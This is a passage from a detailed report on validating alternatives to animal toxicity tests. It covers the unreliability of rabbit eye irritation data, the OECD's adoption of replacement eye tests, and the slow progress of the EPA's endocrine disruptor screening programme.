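A substance can appear in more than one row if its studies disagreed. The rabbit test is fairly consistent for harmless chemicals and for the most damaging ones, but not for those in between. After a 2A result, a repeat study was almost twice as likely to find no classifiable irritation as to find 2A again. The 94% agreement for harmless chemicals is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because most of the substances were harmless and even a poor test would often have repeated a negative result.

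These figures may be biased in either direction. Of the 9,782 entries, 2,076 were results carried over from a similar substance rather than new tests. Sixty-nine substances had exactly 45 entries each, which suggests that companies copied one set of studies into many files. Copying would make the test look more consistent than it is. Other problems would make it look less consistent. Luechtefeld and colleagues used software to read each company's own description of its result, and older European rules required an average corneal score of 2 for an irritant, whereas the UN system requires 1. Two identical studies could therefore have received different labels.

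A smaller but cleaner dataset shows a similar pattern. Barroso, Pfannenbecker and colleagues assembled a reference database of Draize studies in *Cosmetics Europe compilation of historical serious eye damage/eye irritation in vivo data* (2016), and the OECD's *Supporting Document on Defined Approach for Surfactants for Serious Eye Damage* (2025) compares results for the chemicals that had repeat studies. Of the 17 chemicals with at least one Category 1 result, 11 had the same result every time. The figure was 17 of 19 for chemicals with at least one "no category" result, but only 4 of 12 for those with at least one Category 2 result.

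Using fewer rabbits probably made the test even less reliable. Regulators originally required six per chemical and later cut this to three or fewer, partly because several analyses had found that three gave nearly the same results. NICEATM's *Reduction of the Number of Animals Required for Ocular Irritancy Testing* (2005) reviews these analyses. In one, based on 185 petroleum products, subsets of three rabbits always agreed with the full six for non-irritants, and 75% of the time for severe irritants. For products in between, they agreed only 29% of the time under one classification system and 55% under another. Even these figures overstate the agreement, because the three rabbits were among the six they were compared with.

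### The ceiling on a perfect test

Errors in the reference data count against a new test even when the new test is right. Suppose 20 of 100 chemicals really cause serious eye damage. The rabbit test detects 17 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the other 80, so the reference data list 21 chemicals as severe. Now a laboratory tries a perfect new test, which flags exactly the right 20. Its measured performance is:

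sensitivity = 17 ÷ 21 = 81%

specificity = 76 ÷ 79 = 96%

The new test appears to miss four severe irritants and raise three false alarms. All seven errors are the rabbit test's.

More generally, let *a* be the share of chemicals that the rabbit test classifies correctly and *b* the share that the new test does. If there are only two categories and the tests make independent mistakes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

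agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If the rabbit test is right 85% of the time, a perfect test (*b* = 1) will agree with it 85% of the time. A test that is right 90% of the time will agree with it only 78% of the time, although it makes a third fewer mistakes than the rabbit test. A second rabbit study would agree with the first 74.5% of the time. A regulator who required 90% agreement would reject all three.

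A new test can score above this ceiling only by repeating the rabbit test's mistakes, so the procedure favors tests that imitate the rabbit test. Prinsen's laboratory considered using pig eyes from slaughterhouses, which resemble human eyes more closely. It chose chicken eyes partly because a chicken's cornea is about as thick as a rabbit's, and the test had to match rabbit results to be accepted.

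The same reasoning applies to the correlations in the 1995 study. If two rabbit studies of the same chemicals correlate at *r*, a perfect test would correlate with either of them at √*r*. Balls and colleagues cite computer simulations in which the variability of rabbit scores limited the correlation for a perfectly reproducible test to 0.89 to 0.95 when the chemicals covered most of the scale. For mild substances scoring 0 to 40, typical of cosmetics ingredients, the limit was 0.65 to 0.80, because the variability is larger relative to the real differences between chemicals.

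The best tests in the 1995 study reached correlations of only about 0.55. If noise in the rabbit data were the only cause, repeat rabbit studies would correlate at about 0.30 (0.55²), but the simulated limits for the full scale imply 0.79 to 0.90. Unless the simulations badly underestimated the noise, it explains only a modest part of the failure. Noise is a much better explanation for the poor results in the studies of mild cosmetics.

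The chicken eye test gives some further evidence. In 1996 Prinsen published results for 44 substances that his laboratory had tested on both chicken eyes and rabbits, and the overall correlation was 0.90. The same test was one of the nine that had failed a year earlier. Matched samples and consistent rabbit work probably helped a great deal, but the developer's own laboratory did the testing on its own mix of products, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better rabbit data and how much from easier substances.

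### Asking for less

Progress came from no longer requiring one test to cover every classification. A laboratory starts with a test that identifies only serious eye damage in a "top-down" strategy, or with one that identifies only chemicals needing no label in a "bottom-up" strategy. Both strategies start with the classifications that the rabbit test itself assigns most consistently.

A narrower claim also makes missed irritants less dangerous, because regulators can accept a positive result and follow a negative one with an animal test, as they did with the early mouse allergy test. Germany had accepted positive results from the hen's egg test on this basis since 1992.

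In 2004 ICCVAM and NICEATM, working with ECVAM, began a retrospective review of four tests from the 1995 study. They asked only whether the tests could identify corrosives and severe irritants (ICCVAM, *Expert Panel Report*, 2005), and found that two of them could.

The cow cornea test uses a cornea from a slaughtered animal, clamped in a small chamber. A technician applies a liquid for ten minutes or a solid for four hours, then measures how much light the cornea blocks (its opacity) and how much dye leaks through it. The result is the opacity reading plus 15 times the dye reading. In the chicken eye test, a technician applies the chemical to a whole eye for ten seconds, then grades swelling, clouding and dye uptake from I to IV. A chemical counts as severely irritating if at least two of the three grades are IV.

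ICCVAM assembled chicken eye test data on 174 substances, including 59 from the 1995 study. It compared the results with regulatory categories instead of the single rabbit score. In 2006 it concluded that the chicken eye and cow cornea tests could both serve as screens for severe damage, with exceptions. Both gave too many false positives for alcohols and missed too many severe irritants among solids. The chicken eye test also missed too many severely irritating surfactants, and the cow cornea test gave too many false positives for ketones. According to the Danish review, the cow cornea test agreed with rabbit irritancy classes for 80% to 85% of more than 200 substances overall, though these results came from laboratories with long experience of the method.

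Prinsen and colleagues complain that ICCVAM acknowledged the variability of the rabbit data but still treated them as correct. ICCVAM also excluded some chemicals whose rabbit studies had ended before day 21, including two severe irritants that the chicken eye test had identified. Prinsen and colleagues developed that test, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the ceiling calculation supports their broader point that ICCVAM's error rates partly reflected errors in the rabbit data.

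ICCVAM and ECVAM's scientific committee endorsed both tests in 2007, according to Kandárová and Letašiová. The United States accepted the cow cornea test in 2008, according to the Canadian Council on Animal Care's *Eye Irritation/Corrosion*. The OECD adopted the two tests in 2009 as Test Guidelines 437 (cow) and 438 (chicken), 17 years after the European study began. In 2013 it extended both to identify chemicals that need no label. A company could then classify the clearest cases at either end of the irritation scale without rabbits, and needed rabbits mainly for chemicals in the middle.

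Two more of the nine methods from 1995 later became guidelines for limited uses. In 2012, the OECD adopted the fluorescein leakage test, which measures dye passing through a layer of kidney cells, but only for identifying severe damage from certain water-soluble chemicals. EYTEX's developers reworked it into Ocular Irritection, according to ECVAM's scientific committee (ESAC, 2016), and Kojima lists its adoption in 2019. Four of the nine methods were eventually accepted, which suggests that the original goals were a large part of the problem, although the protocols and methods of analysis had also improved.

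### Classifying the middle

The remaining difficulty was Category 2, where rabbit results are least consistent. The OECD addressed it with defined approaches, the fixed combinations it had already used for skin allergy. It accepted two for liquids other than surfactants in June 2022, one for solids in June 2024 and one for surfactants in 2025, all under Test Guideline 467.

For surfactants, the laboratory first applies the sample to a layer of human cells that resembles the surface of the cornea. If more than 60% of the cells survive (50% for solids on one of the two permitted tissues), the sample needs no label. Otherwise, the laboratory exposes corneal cells to a 0.5% solution of the sample for five minutes. If no more than 20% survive, the sample belongs in Category 1. All other samples go into Category 2, so neither test has to detect moderate irritation directly.

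The OECD compared this approach with rabbit results for 50 samples. It applied the same minimum targets that its experts had previously agreed on for liquids.

| Rabbit result | Samples | Predicted Category 1 | Predicted Category 2 | Predicted no category | Minimum correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 23 | 91% | 9% | 0% | 75% |
| Category 2 | 10 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| No category | 17 | 6% | 18% | 76% | 70% |

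The targets make some allowance for the rabbit test's unreliability by requiring only half of Category 2 chemicals to be classified correctly. The approach met all three minimums and never classified an irritant as harmless. It narrowly exceeded a separate 5% limit on harmless samples placed in Category 1, but with 17 harmless samples, a single error comes to 6%.

The results for Category 2 are much less certain than they look in the table. Seven of ten were correct, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 93%. The developers had also used 32 of the 50 samples to design the approach. The OECD excluded surfactants whose rabbit studies conflicted, which made the reference data cleaner but probably removed some of the hardest cases.

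Companies can now place many liquids, solids and surfactants in one of the three main categories without new animal tests, but a few chemicals cannot go through the component tests for technical reasons. The OECD found no undiluted Category 2 surfactant with suitable data, so it advises caution when the approach places an undiluted surfactant in that category. Laboratory tests also cannot track an eye's healing over three weeks, so testers have to infer permanent damage from the initial injury.

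The defined approaches also do not separate 2A from 2B. The EU does not use that distinction, but countries that use it still need rabbit data to make it. Rabbit results are unreliable here too. Of the 86 substances in the REACH data with at least one 2B result, 77 also had a study that found no classifiable irritation.

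## Hormone disruption screening: a law that required validated tests before any existed

Regulators could keep using the rabbit eye test while toxicologists looked for a replacement, but American regulators had no established set of tests for chemicals that disrupt hormones. In 1996 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to test every pesticide for such effects using validated tests. The agency sent out its first test orders 13 years later.

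Glands release hormones into the blood to control growth, reproduction and metabolism. Hormones act on receptors, proteins in or on cells that respond to a particular hormone. An endocrine disruptor is a chemical that interferes with a hormone, for example by mimicking or blocking it. Even a small disturbance can do lasting harm during pregnancy or early life.

### What the law required

The Food Quality Protection Act of August 1996 required the EPA to develop a screening programme, "using appropriate validated test systems and other scientifically relevant information", to determine whether substances may affect people in the way natural oestrogen does. According to EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023), the agency had to implement the programme by August 1999 and report to Congress by August 2000.

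In 1998 the EPA went further than the Act required. It followed the advice of a committee drawn from industry, government, universities and campaign groups, and added androgens (male sex hormones such as testosterone), thyroid hormones and effects on wildlife. The committee estimated that 62,000 chemicals would need screening and proposed two tiers of tests. The first tier identifies chemicals that can interact with a hormone system. The second, which is slower and more expensive, establishes whether the interaction does harm and at what dose.

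The EPA maintains that it met the 1999 deadline because it had begun to implement the programme and the Act does not specify when implementation must end. That reading may be tenable, but by August 1999 the agency had not validated any of its first-tier tests. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA that month.

### Eleven tests for three hormone systems

A chemical can disrupt hormones by acting on a receptor, by changing how much hormone the body makes, or by damaging a gland. No single test covers all of these, so the EPA assembled a first-tier battery of 11 tests, five that use cells or tissue and six that use live animals.

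| Test | Hormone system | What the laboratory measures |
|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor binding | Oestrogen | Whether the chemical displaces oestrogen from its receptor |
| Oestrogen receptor activation | Oestrogen | Whether the chemical makes the receptor switch on a gene in human cells |
| Uterotrophic | Oestrogen | Growth of the uterus in rats that make little oestrogen of their own |
| Androgen receptor binding | Androgen | Whether the chemical displaces an androgen from its receptor |
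| Hershberger | Androgen | Growth of the prostate and related organs in castrated rats |
| Aromatase | Oestrogen | Activity of the enzyme that turns androgens into oestrogens |
| Steroidogenesis | Oestrogen, androgen | How much sex hormone human cells produce |
| Female pubertal | Oestrogen, thyroid | Age at puberty, organ weights and thyroid changes in young rats |
| Male pubertal | Androgen, thyroid | The same in young males |
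| Fish reproduction | Oestrogen, androgen | Egg-laying, fertility and egg-yolk protein in the blood |
| Amphibian metamorphosis | Thyroid | How tadpoles develop towards frogs |

The binding test can't show whether a chemical switches the oestrogen receptor on or just occupies it and keeps oestrogen out, so a laboratory also runs the activation test. The Hershberger test uses castrated rats, which make very little testosterone, so their prostates grow only if the chemical acts like an androgen. To find a blocker, the laboratory also gives the rats testosterone and checks whether the chemical reduces the growth. Male fish normally make hardly any egg-yolk protein, so finding it in their blood suggests that the chemical acts like oestrogen.

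EPA staff have no fixed rule for turning the 11 results into a conclusion. They weigh the results along with other data and decide whether the chemical needs second-tier tests. A positive result in a cell test means only that the chemical can interact with part of a hormone system. Jacobs and colleagues note that cell tests for hormone activity were among the first that validation studies initially checked only for reliability, not for how well they predicted effects in animals. Their sponsors therefore had less to prove than the sponsors of the skin corrosion tests, but still struggled.

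### What went wrong in the laboratories

The EPA first hoped to validate the oestrogen receptor binding test from existing data. An expert panel found the data insufficient, and in August 2002 the agency began a study in several laboratories. It expected to finish, including peer review, by October 2004. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls* (2011), some laboratories did not produce reasonable results, equipment failed and there were problems with contracts. The EPA repeatedly postponed the completion date, and the test was not ready until April 2009.

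Other candidate tests never entered the battery. The EPA stopped developing a thyroid test on frogs in 2003 and replaced it with the amphibian metamorphosis test. On its advisers' recommendation, it abandoned a test on slices of testis. Another test exposed rats in the womb and through their mothers' milk, but a trial showed that it was too complex and slow for a screen.

Developers of similar tests outside the battery also had trouble. ER CALUX uses cells that produce light when a chemical activates the oestrogen receptor. The first version gave encouragingly repeatable results in the lead laboratory, but other laboratories could not get it to work. Its developers built a new line from human bone cancer cells, adding a gene for the human oestrogen receptor and a light-producing gene that the receptor switches on. The new cells were more stable and gave a stronger signal. The developers had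 described the new line by 2005 and in 2010 reported its successful transfer. The OECD later included the test in Test Guideline 455.

An androgen test failed earlier, in the lead laboratory, where repeat results varied too much. The cells also contained the glucocorticoid receptor, which responds to stress hormones such as cortisol. This receptor can switch on some of the same genes as the androgen receptor, so a chemical that acted only on the stress hormone system could look like an androgen. The developers made a new cell line without the receptor, and the test using it passed validation.

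Sponsors abandoned the MCF-7 test, the breast cancer cell test with only 54% agreement between laboratories (14 of 26 results). If the results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement is about 33% to 73%, entirely below the customary 80% target. Oestrogen makes the cells multiply, so a chemical that blocks oestrogen should slow their growth. But a chemical that poisons the cells also slows their growth, which makes true blockers hard to identify and may be one reason for the low agreement.

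### Why the first orders came in 2009

The EPA and the Natural Resources Defense Council settled their lawsuit in January 2001. The agency agreed to use its "best efforts" to meet a timetable. The Inspector General later compared that timetable with what happened.

| Step | Target | Actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft list of the first chemicals | December 2002 | June 2007 | 4 years 6 months |
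| Validation of first-tier tests | December 2003 | October 2009 | 5 years 10 months |
| Start of first-tier testing | December 2003 | October 2009 | 5 years 10 months |
| Start of second-tier testing | December 2004 | Not begun by February 2011 | More than 6 years |

The targets were unrealistic. EPA staff had assumed that prevalidation and validation would each take at most a year. One manager told the inspectors that programme staff did not understand how much work validation involved until several years after the settlement. The agency also struggled to hire contract laboratories, and some of those it hired couldn't do the work. By the end of the 2007 financial year, it had validated three of the 20 tests then under consideration across both tiers. A year later, it had validated 12.

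The EPA replied to the inspectors that the most important cause of the delay was the unpredictable difficulty of validation, and that it had worked at least as fast as ICCVAM and the OECD. The comparison is reasonable, since the mouse allergy test took 13 years from its first evaluations to an OECD guideline, and the EPA was working on a whole battery of tests at once. The inspectors accepted that the task was difficult but also blamed poor management. The programme had no overall plan, and it kept extending its deadlines by a few months at a time instead of setting a realistic date. With better management, the EPA would at least have told Congress sooner that the tests were years away.

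Other explanations for the delay before 2009 are weaker. The lawsuit produced deadlines and does not seem to have held up any work. There was also a dispute over the list of chemicals, because manufacturers feared customers would stop buying anything on it. The EPA thought this fear had no scientific basis but still postponed publishing the list. Programme managers said the postponement caused no overall delay, since testing could not start until validation was complete.

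Adding androgens, thyroid hormones and wildlife meant more tests to validate, but the oestrogen receptor binding test, which is closest to what the Act asked for, was ready only six months before the full battery. An oestrogen-only programme would have started much sooner only if the extra work had been taking staff and money away from that test. Congress gave the programme $86.6 million between the 1999 and 2009 financial years, and the managers did not cite a lack of funds from Congress in their explanations, though they had underestimated the resources they would need.

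### Validated tests that the EPA hardly used

Between October 2009 and February 2010 the EPA ordered companies to run the first-tier tests on 67 chemicals, mostly pesticides and some inert ingredients (the other substances in a pesticide product). Companies had 90 days to reply and two years to submit data. The EPA issued 762 orders, because several companies may sell the same chemical (Cowles and Dix, 2015, *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program*). Fifteen of the 67 chemicals dropped out before testing because companies cancelled eight pesticides and stopped selling seven inert ingredients for use in pesticides.

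The EPA published its assessments of the other 52 in June 2015 and recommended second-tier tests for 18. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021), by early 2021 the agency had ordered second-tier studies of human health effects for two pesticides and no wildlife studies. Congress had asked it to publish a second list of chemicals by October 2010 and then issue 25 orders a year. The EPA published a final list of 109 in June 2013 but had not issued orders for any of them.

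The first-tier tests were ready throughout this period, so validation explains little of the delay. It may have held up the second tier for a while, since four of the five second-tier tests still lacked validation in 2011. Staff told the inspectors that the main problem was a lack of support from senior managers. One said managers had told them to act as if the programme no longer had a budget, although Congress was still funding it. In 2021 the programme had $7.5 million, close to its yearly average before 2010, unadjusted for inflation. It had only about four full-time staff, though budget officials said the money would have supported at least seven.

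In January 2025, EPA (2025) blamed the leadership of the first Trump administration and the White House's repeated proposals to end the programme's funding. The Biden administration issued the statement, but the inspectors' interviews partly support it. The statement doesn't explain why the agency sent out no orders for the second list between June 2013 and January 2017. During those years the EPA was developing faster, automated tests, which it later gave as one reason it had not completed its hormone assessments. The prospect of better tests therefore seems to have delayed the use of tests that the agency had spent ten years validating.

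The agency also changed its assessment method after seeing the results. It had published its criteria for weighing first-tier data in 2011 and applied them in 2015. Managers later had staff reassess the data under a new approach that had gone through neither public comment nor scientific review. The draft reassessment found that none of the wildlife studies was necessary. Staff applied the new approach only to the 17 pesticides for which the EPA had recommended such studies, and not to the 35 chemicals it had cleared. The reassessment could therefore reduce the number of positives but could not identify a chemical that the first assessment had missed. The inspectors warned that this selective use could look biased.

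*Failure to Launch* (2022) is harsher still. It argues that the programme had not identified any pesticide as an endocrine disruptor or led to any regulatory action, and it blames poor planning and mistaken expectations of the tests.

### Regulation without the screening programme

The EPA did regulate hormone effects during these years through its ordinary pesticide reviews. Between August 1999 and September 2009, it reviewed 1,095 pesticides and regulated 79 of them (7%) based on endocrine effects. The Inspector General points out that none of these decisions resulted from the screening programme.

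The reviews could detect such effects because pesticide companies already had to submit long animal studies. In a two-generation reproduction study, a laboratory doses rats and their offspring and records fertility, sexual development and the condition of hormone-sensitive organs. The EPA updated its guideline for this study in 1998 and soon required it for every new conventional pesticide, a category that excludes antimicrobial and biological products. The study is also a second-tier test in the screening programme, so for many newer pesticides the agency already had second-tier evidence on oestrogen and androgen effects while it was still validating the first-tier tests.

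An ordinary review can deal with a hormone effect, as the EPA's review of the insecticide fipronil did. Animal studies found that fipronil affects the thyroid, and the EPA based most of the exposure limits in its risk assessment on those effects. When another organ is more sensitive than the hormone system, a limit that protects it should also prevent hormone effects that appear only at higher doses. But the EPA concedes that it often failed to explain whether its decisions protected people from hormone disruption.

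Pesticide companies used this overlap to argue against the programme. According to the campaign group Beyond Pesticides, the trade association CropLife America led a petition that called the programme "unnecessary and redundant" given existing data requirements. In 2023 the EPA accepted part of this argument and said it would not normally ask for first-tier data on oestrogen and androgen effects in people if it had an adequate two-generation study. The Act had always allowed "other scientifically relevant information" alongside validated tests, so the agency could probably have taken this approach much earlier.

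It would not have solved the whole problem. When the EPA examined 403 conventional pesticides in 2023, it had adequate oestrogen and androgen data for only 86. The second list also included industrial chemicals in drinking water, which ordinary pesticide reviews do not cover.

### A computer model in place of three tests

By 2012 the EPA had reduced its list of chemicals for screening to about 10,000. At the 25 orders a year that Congress wanted, getting through them would have taken 400 years, even if each order covered a different chemical. The agency therefore turned to ToxCast, a research programme in which robots test large numbers of chemicals on cells and proteins.

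The oestrogen receptor model combines 18 automated tests of different steps in the receptor's normal action. A chemical first binds to the receptor. Two receptors then pair up, attach to DNA and switch on genes, and some cells begin to multiply. A true oestrogen should affect most of these steps. A chemical that merely interferes with one measuring technique, for example by glowing under the detector's light, should give a positive result only in tests that use that technique. The model calculates which explanation best fits all 18 results and scores the chemical from 0 (no activity) to 1 (as active as the body's main oestrogen).

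EPA scientists led by Patience Browne published the main check of the model in 2015. They compared its results with well-established cell-test results for about 40 reference chemicals, and with reliable results from the uterotrophic test on rats for a similar number. The model classified 93% of the chemicals correctly in the first comparison and 86% in the second. These figures are uncertain because there were so few chemicals. For example, 37 correct answers out of 40 give a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 98%. The check relied on agreement among different tests and with the reference data, rather than on several laboratories running one protocol, as in classical validation.

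A panel of outside scientists discussed the approach in December 2014, according to EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024). In June 2015 the agency announced that it planned to accept the model's results in place of the first-tier oestrogen receptor binding, oestrogen receptor activation and uterotrophic tests. It invited public comments on the plan but had not published its replies six years later. A January 2023 EPA paper described the oestrogen model as validated, along with a similar androgen model that can replace the androgen receptor binding test. By then the agency had results from the two models for more than 1,800 chemicals, compared with the 52 that had completed the original battery.

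Relying on the models has drawbacks. Like some of the skin allergy tests, the automated tests can miss a chemical that becomes active only after the body has changed it. The uterotrophic test avoids this problem because it uses a live rat. Some substances are also hard to test with the automated tests. EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* lists phosphine, methyl bromide and several copper compounds among the pesticides that have no model score.

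The models also cover only two receptors, so they cannot detect chemicals that change how much hormone the body makes or that affect the thyroid. Fipronil shows no activity in either model, although the EPA's risk assessment relies on the chemical's thyroid effects. The agency therefore still expects the aromatase, steroidogenesis, Hershberger and pubertal tests when it asks companies for missing first-tier data on a pesticide.

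These gaps matter because the EPA gives pesticides with no activity in the two models a lower priority for further data, so a false negative could delay the study that would reveal the mistake. A false positive is less serious because it leads to more testing. By contrast, when European regulators first accepted the mouse allergy test, they trusted its positives and followed up its negatives with tests in guinea pigs.

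### The programme in 2026

In December 2022, farmworker and environmental organisations sued the EPA for failing to implement the programme and test all pesticides (Alianza Nacional de Campesinas' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022)). An earlier suit had failed because the court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, according to the news site EHN. The agency published a new strategy in October 2023, while the new case was under way, and a final settlement followed in December 2024.

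Citing limited resources, the EPA deals first with effects on people and with conventional pesticides under the strategy, and leaves wildlife and other ingredients for later. It put 30 pesticides in a high-priority group because they had shown possible oestrogen or androgen activity and lacked adequate animal studies. The agency planned to demand data on them in spring 2024, but sent the demands between September and November, for 24 chemicals. Companies may respond with new data, existing data or a waiver request.

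Progress on the rest has been slow. At the end of March 2026, EPA listed more than 200 lower-priority pesticides and had demanded hormone data for only one, the fungicide tolclofos-methyl. This is partly deliberate, because the agency plans to address each pesticide at its regular review, which happens every 15 years.

The settlement gives the EPA ten years to complete hormone assessments for 86 pesticides, according to the Center for Food Safety's *EPA Ends Decades of Inaction on Assessing Endocrine-Disrupting Harms of Pesticides*. The agency already had adequate oestrogen and androgen data for 86 pesticides in 2023, so these are probably the same ones. If so, the EPA mainly still has to assess their thyroid effects and issue decisions. The deadline is about the end of 2034, 38 years after Congress passed the Act.

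## How long validation took, and where the time went

The EPA took 13 years to go from an Act of Congress to its first orders for hormone tests, but it was preparing a whole battery of tests for use in one country. Most of the other tests had to become OECD guidelines, and the table shows how long that took. The count starts with the first published description for the mouse allergy test, and with the first study in several laboratories for the rest, so it leaves out the years spent inventing those tests. Dashes mark missing dates.

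| Test | Count starts | Trial in several laboratories | Peer review | OECD adoption | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse allergy test (LLNA) | 1986 | last results 1992 | 1998 | 2002 | 16 |
| Rat skin test (corrosion) | 1993 | 1996–1997 | 1998 | 2004 | 11 |
| Corrositex (corrosion) | 1993 | 1996–1997 | 1999 | 2006 | 13 |
| EPISKIN (corrosion) | 1996 | 1996–1997 | 1998 | 2004 | 8 |
| EpiDerm (corrosion) | 1997 | 1997–1999 | 2000 | 2004 | 7 |
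| Cow cornea and chicken eye tests | 1992 | 1992–1995 | 2005 | 2009 | 17 |
| h-CLAT (allergy) | 2006 | results 2006 and 2010 | – | 2016 | 10 |
| KeratinoSens (allergy) | 2009 | 2009–2010 | – | 2015 | 6 |
| Fish gill cell test | 2015 | 2015–2016 | – | 2021 | 6 |

The length of validation depends heavily on where the count starts, so the same test can accurately be cited as evidence that validation is slow or that it is quick. The mouse allergy test took 16 years from its first description, 13 from the first evaluations of its modern form, and four from its submission to ICCVAM. American agencies accepted it 21 months after that submission.

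### Is a decade typical?

The ring trial and adoption of the kDPRA, the kinetic allergy test, took three years in total. Adding it to the table gives 11 tests with a median of ten years. The median is 13 years for the seven that the OECD adopted by 2009 and six years for the four it adopted from 2015 onwards. A decade is about right for the whole group, but rather short for the older tests and too long for most of the recent ones.

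These tests are well-documented cases, not a random sample, and all of them succeeded. A test whose sponsors gave up, as the sponsors of the breast cancer cell test did in 2012, has no total validation time to report.

Published estimates vary even more. Davenport, Curtis‐Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century*, write that developing a guideline often takes more than ten years, from identifying the need to publishing the text. They write that adoption alone takes two years or more, even if the test needs no further validation. The paper covers how quickly chemicals break down in the environment, and its only example for the ten-year figure is a test of biodegradation in seawater.

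Pohl, Morel and colleagues (2025), in *Setting off on the right path*, give a much lower average of two to five years. They do not show how they arrived at it, and they were writing a guide to encourage scientists to take part, so they had some reason to make the process look manageable. At the other extreme, Schmeisser, Miccoli and colleagues (2023), in *New approach methodologies in human regulatory toxicology*, report that some methods took up to 20 years from invention to regulatory acceptance. Two eye tests in the European study of 1992 took at least that long. The fluorescein leakage test became a guideline in 2012 and EYTEX in 2019.

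These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. A validation study of a finished test might take two years and adoption another two or three, which fits the range Pohl and colleagues give. The total passes ten years if it includes invention and refinement, or if a trial fails and the sponsor has to start again.

None of these estimates seems to rest on a count of guidelines, and nobody appears to have published such a count. The closest is Kojima's list of the OECD's non-animal guidelines for human health, which numbered 31 by November 2024. It gives the year each method was published but not the year work on it began, so it cannot show how long each took.

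### The laboratory trial is often the short part

A ring trial can take up little of the total validation time, as it did for the fish gill cell test. This test is meant to indicate how poisonous a chemical is to fish without exposing live ones. A technician adds the chemical at several concentrations to gill cells from rainbow trout and finds the concentration that halves the cells' viability. The five laboratories in the ring trial ran 90 tests in total, compared with 540 for EPISKIN. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the laboratory phase took less than two years, but the OECD did not adopt the test until five years later.

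KeratinoSens was similar. Its ring trial took less than a year, and adoption came about five years later. The main skin corrosion trial took 16 months, but the guidelines came more than six years after its final reports. Jacobs and colleagues use cases like these to argue that regulators would save little time by dropping ring trials. Several of them work for companies that develop or use such tests, so they know the process firsthand, but they also chose the examples. A trial is quick when the test is ready for it, but the water flea test was not ready, and nine years passed between its first European ring test and the final one.

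The work before and after a trial can take as long as the trial itself. ECVAM needed almost a year to find and buy 60 suitable chemicals for the skin corrosion study. In Japan, more than 50 institutions took part in one study of eye irritation tests. Kojima recalls that the data sheet was incomplete and the statistical analysis took over a year.

### Tests that were not ready

Jacobs and colleagues think the delay often comes at the start, when developers send a test to other laboratories before they have refined it enough. They list 11 tests that had problems during validation.

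| Test | What went wrong | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ER CALUX (oestrogen) | Other laboratories could not get the first cell line to work | New cell line, later adopted |
| Androgen receptor test | Results varied too much in the lead laboratory | New cell line, later validated |
| MCF-7 (oestrogen) | Laboratories agreed on only 54% of results | Abandoned |
| h-CLAT (allergy) | Agreement between laboratories was below target | New trials, later adopted |
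| U-SENS (allergy) | Transfer to other laboratories failed | New protocol, later adopted |
| Interleukin-18, single cell layer (allergy) | Results were poorly reproducible | Abandoned |
| Interleukin-18, reconstructed skin (allergy) | Sensitivity was low and runs often failed the acceptance criteria | Abandoned |
| Comet test (DNA damage) | The positive control tested negative in two laboratories | Better protocol, later adopted |
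| Embryonic stem cell test | Culture dishes differed between regions | No guideline |
| Cell survival test (acute poisoning) | An experienced laboratory had altered the protocol | Retraining |
| EST-1000 (skin irritation) | Tissue arrived late | Later adopted |

In the first eight cases, the problem was with the test or its protocol. The last three failed, at least at first, because of supplies or working habits, which a developer is less likely to anticipate.

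Laboratories on both sides of the Atlantic, all experienced with this kind of test, took part in validating EST-1000, a reconstructed skin model. On several occasions the living tissue arrived at least a day late. The laboratories had no instructions for this, so they used it anyway, and the failed runs and inconsistent results coincided with the late deliveries. The OECD eventually added the model to its skin irritation guideline under its new name, epiCS. Kojima dates the addition to 2019.

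The altered protocol would have been hard to find if only one laboratory had been running the test. The experienced laboratory's results looked wrong only because they differed from those of both the lead laboratory and a newcomer. The organisers found the cause when they brought people together for training and went through the protocol with them. PEPPER, a French organisation that helps validate hormone tests, has reported similar but more ordinary problems, such as mistakes in reporting data and vague instructions that laboratories interpret differently.

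Failures like these can delay validation by years because nobody may adjust the protocol once the laboratories in a blind trial are testing coded samples. The organisers have to finish the round, correct the fault and run another. The comet test went through this more than once. After the organisers had dealt with the faulty control results, they began the formal validation with four substances. One of them, 2-AAF, damages DNA only after the body's enzymes have changed it, and the laboratories could not reproduce each other's results for it. Experts then had to review other data on the substance. ER CALUX took even longer, with eight years between the description of its first version in 2002 and the report of a successful transfer.

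Seven of the 11 tests eventually overcame their problems, so a failed trial more often delayed a test than ended it. Because Jacobs and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, the proportion may not hold for tests in general.

### The embryonic stem cell test

The embryonic stem cell test received scientific endorsement fairly quickly but never became an OECD guideline. The test uses stem cells from a mouse embryo, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. A laboratory lets them form floating clusters, in which some turn into beating heart muscle, and checks whether a chemical prevents this at concentrations too low to kill cells. Such a chemical might also disturb the development of a real embryo, a risk that regulators otherwise investigate by dosing pregnant animals.

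The European Commission paid for the whole validation. The organisers published the prevalidation results in 1999 and the formal trial results in 2002, and ECVAM's scientific advisers endorsed the test that year. The first skin corrosion tests became guidelines six years after their endorsement. At that pace, the stem cell test would have become a guideline by about 2008.

Instead, laboratories still had trouble running it. At a 2009 conference in Rome, researchers reported that the clusters were sticking to the culture dishes. An endorsement based on a European trial had not ensured that a competent laboratory elsewhere could repeat the procedure. In 2024 Jacobs and colleagues wrote that the test had still not progressed at EURL ECVAM. They were discussing versions with both human and mouse cells, so they probably did not mean the original mouse test ECVAM's advisers had endorsed. No version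 appears in Kojima's list of guidelines.

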